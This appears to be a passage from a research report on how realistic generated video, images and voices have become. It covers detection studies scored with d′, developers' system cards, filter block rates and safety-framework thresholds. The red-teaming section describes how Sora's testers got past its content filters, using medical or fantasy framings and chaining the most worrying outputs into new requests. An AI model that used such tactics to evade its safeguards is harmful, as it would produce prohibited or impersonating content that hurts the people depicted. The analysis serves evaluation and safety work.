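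The best score on the original version of Physics-IQ rose from 29.5 in January 2025 to 62.6 by June 2026, according to Rädsch and colleagues. A straight line through those two points reaches 100, the level of a second real recording, around the start of 2028. I wouldn't put much weight on that date. The 2026 score comes from a method that improves a model's physics while it generates, so the line mixes better models with better ways of using them. Sora 2's unexplained 30-point fall is also almost as large as the 33-point rise the line depends on.

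## Tests of whether people can tell generated video from real video

In the standard test of whether generated video deceives people, researchers shuffle real clips with generated ones made to match them and ask each viewer to label every clip as real or fake. They usually trim the clips to the same length and resolution so that viewers can't use either to spot the fakes. Scoring the answers is harder than it looks, and researchers have described some published results as "near chance" when they were well above it.

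### Why the share of right answers misleads

Raw accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, depends on how many of the clips are generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 student reviewers judged whether footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies was real or generated. About 90% of the clips were generated. The reviewers were right about 61% of the time, whereas answering "generated" for every clip would have been right about 90% of the time.

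The share of fakes caught is also misleading on its own, because a suspicious viewer catches more fakes by calling more clips fake. One reviewer in the crisis study caught 18.8% of the generated clips and another caught 87.5%. Much of that gap came from how readily reviewers called clips generated, since the share of real clips they accepted as real also ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates ability from habit. Suppose every clip gives a viewer some impression of fakeness. The impressions from real clips form a bell curve, those from fakes form another of the same width but further along, and the viewer answers "fake" whenever an impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

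d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real clips called fake)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer who can't tell the difference scores 0 wherever the cut-off is.

A suspicious viewer might catch 80% of fakes but also call 60% of real clips fake, while a trusting viewer catches 40% of fakes and calls 20% of real clips fake. Both have a d′ of 0.59, meaning they are equally good at telling fake from real, although the suspicious viewer catches twice as many fakes. In a feed where one clip in ten is fake, the suspicious viewer would be right 44% of the time and the trusting one 76%.

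### The calculation on real studies

For DF26, Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips of one person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities. The viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and called 24.0% of the real clips fake. Since z(52.6%) is 0.07 and z(24.0%) is −0.71, d′ is about 0.77. (The counts for the individual generators add up to 51.1% caught, which would give 0.73.)

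Viewers tested by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of generated videos fake and 24% of real videos fake. If the generated videos had been indistinguishable from real ones, viewers would have called both fake at the same rate, 24%. They called generated videos fake more than twice as often as that, so they could tell the difference some of the time. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as "barely above chance", in a paper whose title includes "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but that description compares the result with 50% instead of 24%.

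Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 silent clips. Participants identified 43% of the text-to-video clips as generated and mistook 36% of the real clips for generated. This gives a d′ of 0.18, close to the chance value of 0, but the estimate rests on only six text-to-video clips.

In the crisis study, reviewers caught 60.3% of fakes and mistook 22.8% of real clips for fakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. They answered "uncertain" for 5 to 6% of clips, whether real or fake. The d′ formula allows only two answers, but counting "uncertain" as "fake" instead of "not fake" changes d′ by only about 0.01.

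Two other tests fall in between. Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports how 1,043 people did on clips from the company's own Gen-4.5 model. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults on everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The last column of the table converts d′ into how often a viewer would pick out the generated clip if shown it beside a real one.

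| Study, by date of test or publication | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d′ | Right in a side-by-side test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video, 2025 | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | 55% |
| Xue and colleagues, November 2025 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 0.64 | 67% |
| Runway, January 2026 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 | 60% |
| Liang and colleagues, August 2026 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 76% |
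| Shykula and colleagues, September 2026 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 71% |

Runway's viewers caught more fakes than DF26's viewers did, yet they had less than half the sensitivity.

These figures pool everyone's answers, which understates ability when viewers have different cut-offs for calling a video fake. Pooling the suspicious viewer with the trusting one gives 60% of generated videos caught and 40% of real videos misjudged, a d′ of 0.51, although each viewer alone scores 0.59. Reviewers in the crisis study had very different cut-offs, so a typical reviewer's sensitivity was probably above 1.0. Xue and colleagues instead calculated d′ for each person, and the average was 0.66.

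Runway reported that over 90% of participants in its test could not reliably tell its clips from real video. It counted people as successful if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right, and 9.5% did. The 90% figure depends as much on the length of the test as on the quality of the video. With only 20 clips, a viewer who is right 69% of the time would fail about three times in five, and if every viewer had exactly the average accuracy of 57.1%, about 8% would still pass.

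### What makes fakes easier or harder to catch

Results conflict on whether people detect text-to-video or image-to-video clips more often. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers correctly identified as generated 79% of image-to-video clips, which start from a still picture, but only 43% of text-to-video clips and 49% of clips that extended real footage beyond its frame. The text-to-video clips came from Veo 3 and the image-to-video clips from LTX Video, a model built for speed, so the method may not explain the difference. DF26 allows a fairer comparison because the same three open-weight models made clips both ways. Viewers identified 47% of those models' text-to-video clips and 35% of their image-to-video clips.

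DF26's image-to-video clips are more relevant to impersonation than its text-to-video clips, because they start from a frame of a real speaker, while the text-to-video clips show an invented person who fits a written description. Viewers called LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called genuine clips fake, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. They caught Grok Imagine's clips most often, at 76.5%, even though it had the highest Elo rating of the seven models.

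Partly altered real videos can be harder to detect than fully generated ones. In *FakeParts*, Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) tested more than 60 people on clips in which only a region, a stretch of time or the visual style was artificial. They report that detection accuracy was over 30% lower than for fully generated clips.

People's accuracy varies with the subject of the video. In Runway's test, viewers were right 58 to 65% of the time on faces, hands and human actions, but 45 to 47% of the time on animals and architecture. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, people recognised real nature footage as real only 48% of the time. An average over many subjects will therefore make generated faces look more convincing than they are, so a threshold for impersonation needs its own test.

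Some tests used hand-picked clips. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers make several candidates for each clip and kept the best, and Xue and colleagues screened their clips for realism. Runway generated each clip once and used whatever came out, which measures the model's typical output. Picking the best is closer to what a patient forger does.

The crisis study gives some idea of how much a forger could gain by picking the most convincing clips. Liang and colleagues found that 633 of 16,038 generated clips had been called real by five reviewers in a row. About 10% of the clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 passed this test, compared with 0.5% of those from OmniWeaving, an open-weight model. Real footage would pass only about 19% of the time if reviewers judged independently, because each accepted a real clip 72% of the time. A forger using Seedance therefore wouldn't need many attempts to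 get a clip that passes repeated inspection, but would still have to recognise which clip it was.

Shykula, Sarfraz and Xue and their colleagues all removed the sound, partly to allow a fair comparison between models that generate sound and models that don't. Without sound, viewers can't notice a flat voice or lips that lag behind the words. Wang and colleagues kept the sound on clips that had it, and their ten viewers judged 81% of clips correctly when the fakes came from Veo 3.1 Fast and 91% when they came from either of two open-weight models. Sound may not fully explain this accuracy, because the clips' close-ups of cutting and tapping also expose faulty textures. Silent tests still leave out much of what newer models can fake and many of the flaws that could reveal a fake.

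Participants in these experiments know that some clips are fake, whereas people scrolling on a phone usually aren't checking. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a way to test viewers without warning them. One group watches five authentic videos, and another watches four of them and a deepfake. Researchers then ask both groups whether anything seemed out of the ordinary. The difference between the groups' answers shows how much the deepfake stood out to people who weren't looking for one.

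Suspicion can also change over the years. *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, reports that those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos had more doubts about genuine videos shown later. If the public grows warier like this, people will catch more fakes but reject more real footage. Someone who tracked only the share of fakes caught would wrongly conclude that video models had got worse.

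### New video against old face swaps

Viewers in the DF26 experiment also judged clips from two collections of older kinds of fake, made by swapping a face, animating one or redrawing the lips. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++ and 69.8% of those in DeepSpeak v2. They misjudged real clips at similar rates throughout (24.5% and 27.2%), so d′ was about 1.35 for CelebDF++ and 1.13 for DeepSpeak v2, compared with 0.77 for DF26. Because the same people judged all three sets in one sitting, under the same conditions, this comparison is much better evidence of a real difference than a comparison between separate studies would be.

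These results are weaker evidence that people's ability to spot fakes has declined steadily over time. Viewers caught 97% of the fakes made with one CelebDF++ method but only 42% of those made with another. They caught 47.6% of the face swaps from an earlier version of the collection, published in 2020, a smaller share than of DF26's 2026 video. That figure comes from 84 judgements, but it suggests that some face swaps from 2020 were about as hard to spot as a typical generated clip from 2026.

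Automated detectors had more trouble with the change. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, all trained on an older collection of face manipulations, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on CelebDF++ but between 44% and 70% on DF26. The students' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%, so although they were said to be unable to tell fake from real, they did about as well as the best detector on DF26. Retraining that detector on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its score to at least 93% on clips from three commercial models that were not in its training data, but retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 made it worse on average.

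People also did better than software in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, which compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On deepfakes of everyday activities filmed with mobile phones, people scored 78.4% and the detectors 53.7%.

### Whether the results form a trend

In the table above, sensitivity (d′) to generated video tends to rise with time, from 0.18 in 2025 to 0.77 and 1.01 in the latest two studies. This is probably because the studies used different subjects, viewers and ways of choosing clips, and these differences outweighed any effect of better models. A forecaster therefore probably can't predict when d′ will fall below, say, 0.2 by extending the line through past results. That line would put the date in the past and imply that people are getting better at spotting generated video.

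Earlier experiments don't show a clear trend. A 2020 experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, cited in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, found that viewers caught 71% of low-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. The second figure is almost the same as the 25% for LTX 2.3 six years later. *Is this real?* lists other experiments on deepfake video with accuracies from 58% to 89%.

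Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate of accuracy but doesn't show how accuracy changes over time. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts average accuracy at 55.5% overall, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 62.1% for audio. It describes all of these as chance level because their margins of error include 50%. But the range for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so listeners might be unable to detect fakes or fairly good at it. The paper also describes a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake as "worse than chance", which would be true only if people called more than 39% of real items fake. Its literature searches ended in October 2024, so it also predates Veo 3 and Sora 2.

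Generated faces are the best evidence that some generated media has already reached the point where people can't tell it from real media. Several of the early studies in *Is this real?* found viewers no better than chance with still faces, although others found accuracies of 60 to 65%. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* reports a more recent result of 50.7% for ordinary viewers and 57.3% for "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies and found accuracy of 56.1%, which is above chance. It also tested whether publication year, study quality, type of fake and how people gave their answers affected the results, and reports that such variables did. Newer studies tend to differ from older ones in several of these ways at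 once, so it is hard to attribute differences in accuracy to publication year alone.

People may have become worse at detecting generated voices, but the available figures are not directly comparable. In *Warning* (2023), listeners judged about 75% of speech clips correctly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people identified generated voices as generated only about 60% of the time. The 2023 figure covers both real and fake clips, while the 2025 figure covers only fakes, and this difference may explain some or all of the drop. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that cloned voices now sound as realistic as human recordings, but *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people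 performed significantly above chance with both voices and faces.

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether people thought a cloned voice and a real recording came from the same speaker, and about 80% of the time people did. This test is closer to fraud than a real-or-fake test, because someone who gets a call from a relative in trouble is mostly wondering whether it is the relative's voice, and may never consider whether a machine made it. Cloned voices may therefore have crossed a dangerous threshold for fraud while listeners could still tell real voices from fake ones at better than chance.

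Well-made fakes have fooled many viewers in experiments since at least 2020. But almost every team changed the test along with the model, so nobody could have used these results to forecast a threshold date with any confidence.

### A test that could give warning

A useful series would keep everything fixed except the model. It would need:

- One narrow subject that matches the danger, such as a real person speaking to the camera, with the same real clips, prompts and reference photographs in every round. The organisers would keep these secret so that developers can't train on them.
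- Two sets of generated clips, one made in a single attempt and the other chosen as the best of ten.
- Versions with and without sound.
- New viewers each time from the same population, with some of them unwarned.
- A set of old fakes that never changes. If viewers get better at catching those, the viewers have changed, and the organisers can allow for it when they score the new model.
- Both error rates for each viewer, and a threshold for d′ announced in advance.

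Such a test needn't be very large. If 200 viewers each judged five real and five generated clips, the margin of error on a d′ of about 0.8 would be roughly 0.12 either way, assuming the judgements are independent. That would be enough to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 between rounds, but detecting a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would take about 2,600 judgements of real clips and 2,600 of generated clips per round. The organisers would also need many different clips, because testing a thousand people on the same six wouldn't show how the model does on others.

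Asking people whether they can still tell generated video from real video is a poor substitute for testing them, though it would cost less. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of viewers expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

Runway has shown that a developer can run roughly this kind of test around a release. It published its results in the week it launched Gen-4.5's image-to-video feature, and Drew's *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* reported them on launch day. Outsiders therefore got almost no lead time and had no earlier results from which to project a trend. To give months of warning, Runway would have had to run the same test on earlier models and on copies of Gen-4.5 saved during training, and publish the results as they came in.

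## What developers test before they release a model

A developer's staff can use a video model long before anyone else can, so they can test it on viewers before launch. They can test small trial models and copies saved during training, run preference tests in which people compare the model's clips with competitors' clips, and give a limited group of artists and testers early access. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users of the first Sora, from over 60 countries, made more than 500,000 requests in nine months.

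Developers describe a model and its safety tests in a document called a system card, or model card. Outsiders rely heavily on these cards to learn what the developer looked for and found.

### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do without its safeguards. To test impersonation, testers might give an unfiltered model one photograph of a consenting volunteer, have it generate a clip of the volunteer pleading for money, and count how many viewers think the clip is real. A safeguard test measures how often filters and refusals stop prohibited output. Testers might send the finished product a thousand requests that break its rules and count how many prohibited clips it produces.

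If a model makes a convincing clip from a share c of prohibited requests, and the filters block a share b of those clips, then the user gets a convincing prohibited clip from this share of requests:

c × (1 − b)

Suppose last year's model produced the harmful output in 10% of unfiltered attempts, and its filters blocked 95% of attempts. This year's model produces it in 80% of unfiltered attempts, and its filters block 98%. A developer that published only the block rate could truthfully report better filters, even though the user's success rate would have risen from 0.5% to 1.6%.

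Forecasters need to know what a model can do without its filters more than how often those filters block requests. A developer can tighten or loosen its filters at any time, and a rival may soon offer a similar model with weaker ones. For an open-weight model such as MiniMax's H3, the block rate applies only to the company's own hosted service, not to the copies that other people run.

### The first Sora

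OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but at first gave access only to some artists and film-makers and to red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It said it was sharing the research early to get outside feedback and give the public an idea of what was coming. Early that year, red teamers tested a version without the safeguards of the later product. From September to December, red teamers in nine countries worked with successive versions of the product and tested more than 15,000 generations.

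Testers mostly found ways around the filters. Medical, science-fiction or fantasy settings weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added more safeguards. Testers also picked the most worrying clip from a series of attempts and used it as the starting point for the next request. This produced prohibited content that they couldn't get from any single prompt.

The scores in the card come from safeguard tests. On about 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, checks on the request stopped 97.25%, and adding checks on the finished video raised this only to 97.59%. Roughly five samples got through, and with so few, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 6%. OpenAI also tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 computer-written prompts. The filter caught 98.23% of the violating prompts, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were violations.

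The early work with an unprotected Sora came closest to a capability evaluation, but OpenAI published no results from it. The company had good reason to publish them, because persuasion was then one of four categories of severe risk it had promised to track. It acknowledged that Sora might pose such a risk through impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access). It listed precautions, including watermarks and measures against imitating well-known public figures, but gave no score.

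### Sora 2

OpenAI published its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) on the day it released the model, so outsiders had no lead time. The company mentions internal red teamers and external ones from its Red Team Network, but doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or how many clips they made.

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters by running thousands of prompts based on the red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to satisfy any request. It graded the resulting clips, then measured how many unsafe ones its production filters blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

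| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The results table has no rows for fraud, non-sexual impersonation or content involving minors. OpenAI restricted all three in the product, for example by blocking depictions of real people who had not given consent through the app, but gave no figures for how well those restrictions worked.

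A block rate of 98.40% also protects people less well than it appears to. If someone made fifty unsafe clips of a classmate and each had an independent 1.6% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one would get through is 55%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can suspend an account after the first few. The two Sora cards also don't form a trend, because the company used different prompts for each and took the second set from attacks that red teamers had already refined.

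The helpful-only model was the right model for a capability evaluation. OpenAI had thousands of prompts to run on it without filters. It could also have made harmless clips of consenting people, mixed them with real footage, and tested whether a few hundred viewers could tell them apart. OpenAI reports no such test, though in the same card it describes Sora 2's output as "hyperrealistic" and names deception as a concern.

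### OpenAI's image models in 2026

OpenAI has since become more explicit about the danger of realism. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) warned that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) repeated the warning almost word for word. Neither card contains a measurement of how much realism had increased or how many viewers the pictures would fool.

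The April results show that a block rate can be misleading on its own. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 test images broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of them, or 96.1%. In a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request first, 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules, and the filters caught 406, or 87.5%. But the share of all attempts in which a prohibited image got past the filters was nearly the same, at 0.87% in the standard mode and 0.84% in the thinking mode, because a much smaller share of the thinking mode's images broke the rules.

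For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported how often adversarial prompts led to the user being shown an unsafe image. The rates were 1.09% and 1.41% for its two versions, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, and the differences were small enough to be chance. In the sexual category the rates were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which is what one, two and four images from 193 prompts would give. It would take a much larger test to find out whether protection against sexual images had improved.

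The same results suggest that safety on sexual prompts depends heavily on the filters. The stronger version of Images 2.5 answered only 10.4% of these prompts with a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. OpenAI counted deepfakes ("fabricated or compromising depictions of real people") in a category called "other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters. The card therefore gives no separate failure rate for deepfakes, even though they are the new danger it opens with.

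OpenAI evaluated Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 for capabilities related to weapons. It prompted Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert check them. The expert judged a few accurate enough to possibly help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. For Images 2.5, it adapted biology and cybersecurity tests written for language models. The image model had to draw a picture containing its working and its answer, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither version reached the company's "High" threshold.

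OpenAI has published a conclusion about how well an image generator does on a biology exam, but not about how well it can fake a photograph.

### Google's video models

Google has come closer to evaluating how well a model can make deepfakes. For the section on dangerous capabilities in its *Veo 3 Tech Report*, staff considered whether the model could, for example, make tutorials on basic hacking skills or viral videos to raise money. They found little evidence of risk, except that the image-to-video model could make "quite good" deepfakes, though these were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and harder to control, especially in their speech.

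Google gives no figures for this judgement. It doesn't name the dedicated tools or say how many clips were judged or who judged them. By contrast, when it tested Veo 3 for bias, it generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and classified the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender.

Comparing a general model with existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate the danger it adds. If a fraudster can already get better fakes elsewhere, releasing Veo 3 helps them little. But a dedicated tool may require skill, time and a powerful computer, and most people who would misuse a convenient app would never install such a tool. The comparison also goes out of date as soon as the general model improves.

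Google's staff thought that small errors would "mark videos as clearly fake" and that Veo 3's tendency to produce cinematic shots would make realistic coercive videos difficult to create. But in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, ordinary viewers could barely tell Veo 3's text-to-video clips from real ones. Designers had hand-picked those clips, so the result doesn't refute Google's description of typical output, but it suggests that expert review of typical clips is a poor substitute for testing selected clips on ordinary viewers.

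Google also asked whether Veo 3 could produce fake footage of radiological or missile attacks that might circulate as real and cause panic. It mainly assessed technical accuracy, and found that the model depicted missile launches, explosions and nuclear equipment badly. This finding is more reassuring about instructional videos than about panic, because few of the people who might be frightened by a clip know what a missile interception looks like.

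According to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), human raters compared the model's clips with competitors' clips, using 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound, and preferred Veo 3 overall. Google could have measured deception with the same kind of test by replacing the competitors' clips with genuine footage and asking raters which clip was real.

Later cards for Google's video models contain even less about safety results. *Veo 3.1 Lite* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that raters preferred the new model to Veo 3.1 Fast in 54.6% of 1,000 text-to-video comparisons and 47.2% of 646 image-to-video comparisons. The second figure is compatible with no difference. The card's one sentence on safety results states that the tests showed no regression from Veo 3.1. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell what level of safety the company was maintaining.

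When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) listed the kinds of safety tests staff had run, including automated red teaming, but gave no results. It postponed the quality evaluations until the model reached developers and business customers. Subscribers could already use the model, and it was also free on YouTube Shorts that same week, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*.

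According to the May 2026 card, Gemini Omni Flash could change what a person says in an existing video, and Google restricted this ability while it studied how to offer it safely. A year earlier, Veo 3 had made worse deepfakes than specialised tools, partly because it offered weak control over speech. Anyone tracking the weaknesses Google listed for Veo 3 would therefore have been watching speech. Google had also listed legible writing, but it still called perfectly accurate text a challenge for Gemini Omni Flash.

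### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

A developer is more likely to run a test if it has promised to act on the result. Several AI companies make such promises in safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them and describe what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for realistic impersonation or sexual imagery.

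OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle it through rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI keeps its list of tracked risks short to focus on the most severe ones. Its *Preparedness Framework* defends a deliberately high bar, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and leaves lesser harms to the company's other safety work. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

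Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected at once. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks it is still learning to measure. It also called the old framework's coverage of persuasion a strength, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

For video, dropping the persuasion category probably did less harm than critics feared. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion when it released Sora, yet it published no measurements of how persuasive Sora's clips were. But while the category existed, outsiders could ask why those measurements were missing, and now OpenAI can answer that its framework doesn't require them.

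Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model without protective measures might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company included manipulation because its early research suggested that severe harm was most likely to come from manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

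Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory", but it has a method for testing it on people. Researchers record what participants believe, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, another interacts with a model that has no explicit instruction to steer them, and the third interacts with a model that is explicitly instructed to do so. The researchers then measure beliefs again, observe how participants act, and debrief them. Random assignment lets the researchers separate the model's effect from what participants would have come to believe anyway.

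A video generator could in principle reach this threshold, for example if its fake news footage reliably changed how people voted, but the common abuses of generated media don't fit it well. Telephone fraud with a cloned voice targets one person at a time, so it is hardly systematic, and sexual deepfakes don't depend on changing anyone's beliefs. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

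The other companies' frameworks started from similar concerns. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic's framework focused on weapons and automated AI research, Meta's on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's on the same risks as Meta's plus loss of control over a model.

The high bar for severity is defensible in a document about catastrophes, because one sexual deepfake does far less harm than a pandemic. But a framework with that bar will miss harms that reach a very large number of people one at a time, which are the harms image and video models have the longest record of causing.

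Thresholds for impersonation and sexual imagery would not be especially hard to write. For impersonation, a company could promise extra protection once viewers' sensitivity to its best clips of a real speaker falls below some value, say 0.3. For sexual imagery, the company would instead have to measure how often an unfiltered model can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture of a recognisable adult, using volunteers who had agreed to have their faces used this way.

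### Abuse imagery that testers may not make

Developers cannot use consenting volunteers to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery. Making such an image is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries, and companies are not generally exempt when they test their own models. A red teamer who got an unfiltered model to produce one might therefore commit the offence that the test was meant to prevent.

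The law limits what developers can test. OpenAI wrote that its red teaming for Sora followed the advice of Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and stayed within legal restrictions. OpenAI also compared uploads with known abuse images and built a classifier to recognise people under 18, so that it could reject photographs of them as a starting point for video and apply stricter limits to written requests about them. The classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 drawings and other fictional images of children.

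These figures measure one part of a safeguard and don't show what the model could produce if that part failed. Staff can try to infer this by legally testing whether the model makes realistic children in innocent scenes and whether it makes sexual images of adults. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, much as small models trained by Okawa and colleagues learned to draw combinations of shape and colour missing from their training data. For the same reason, a developer that removes abuse images from its training data can't assume that the model is unable to make them. But this inference gives no success rate to track from one model to the next.

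In November 2025 the British government drafted an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to legally test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers could check a model before release, whereas investigators otherwise learn what it can generate from images that offenders have already made.

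How much warning these tests give depends on which version of the model the testers receive. For a hosted service, they need to test the model with its filters on, to see what a customer could get, and with them off, to see what would happen if the filters failed. For an open-weight model, they also need to retrain a copy on legal adult material before testing it, because a model trained without any sexual content may be safe only until somebody retrains it on such content.

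## Past forecasts of image, voice and video generation against what happened

Forecasters have been putting dates and probabilities on generated media since at least 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to check some of the results. Most of these forecasts come from two websites. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community prediction. On Manifold, users trade play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. (Wagers about harm, such as those on election deepfakes, are a separate record.)

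The Brier score grades a yes-or-no forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25, so a higher score is worse than having no opinion. The score also depends on when the forecaster gave the probability, and many of the surviving figures have no date.

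### Five prompts and a three-year bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly within three years. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which had just come out, might put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor thought that truly solving them might be as hard as building general AI.

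The terms, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, set five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, in oils
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art

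On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten tries at each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
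| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Accepted the verdict | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | None |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures as correct. He had replaced the people in his prompts with robots because Imagen did not generate images of people. His readers disagreed that he had won, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

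In December 2022 Metaculus opened a question on whether a model would win the bet during 2023, to Chen's satisfaction. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. Metaculus normally displays the last forecast before a question closes, and this one closed on 31 December 2023. Alexander recalls a 62% forecast from prediction markets but doesn't date it. Both forecasts missed. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, credited DALL·E 3 with two of the five scenes and Midjourney with none. The Brier scores are 0.81 for the 90% forecast and 0.38 for the 62% forecast.

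If the 90% forecast does date from the end of 2023, it is a strange mistake, because DALL·E 3 had been available for about three months and anyone could have tried the five prompts on it. The forecasters who stayed at 90% either hadn't tried them or expected Chen to judge the images more leniently than he did.

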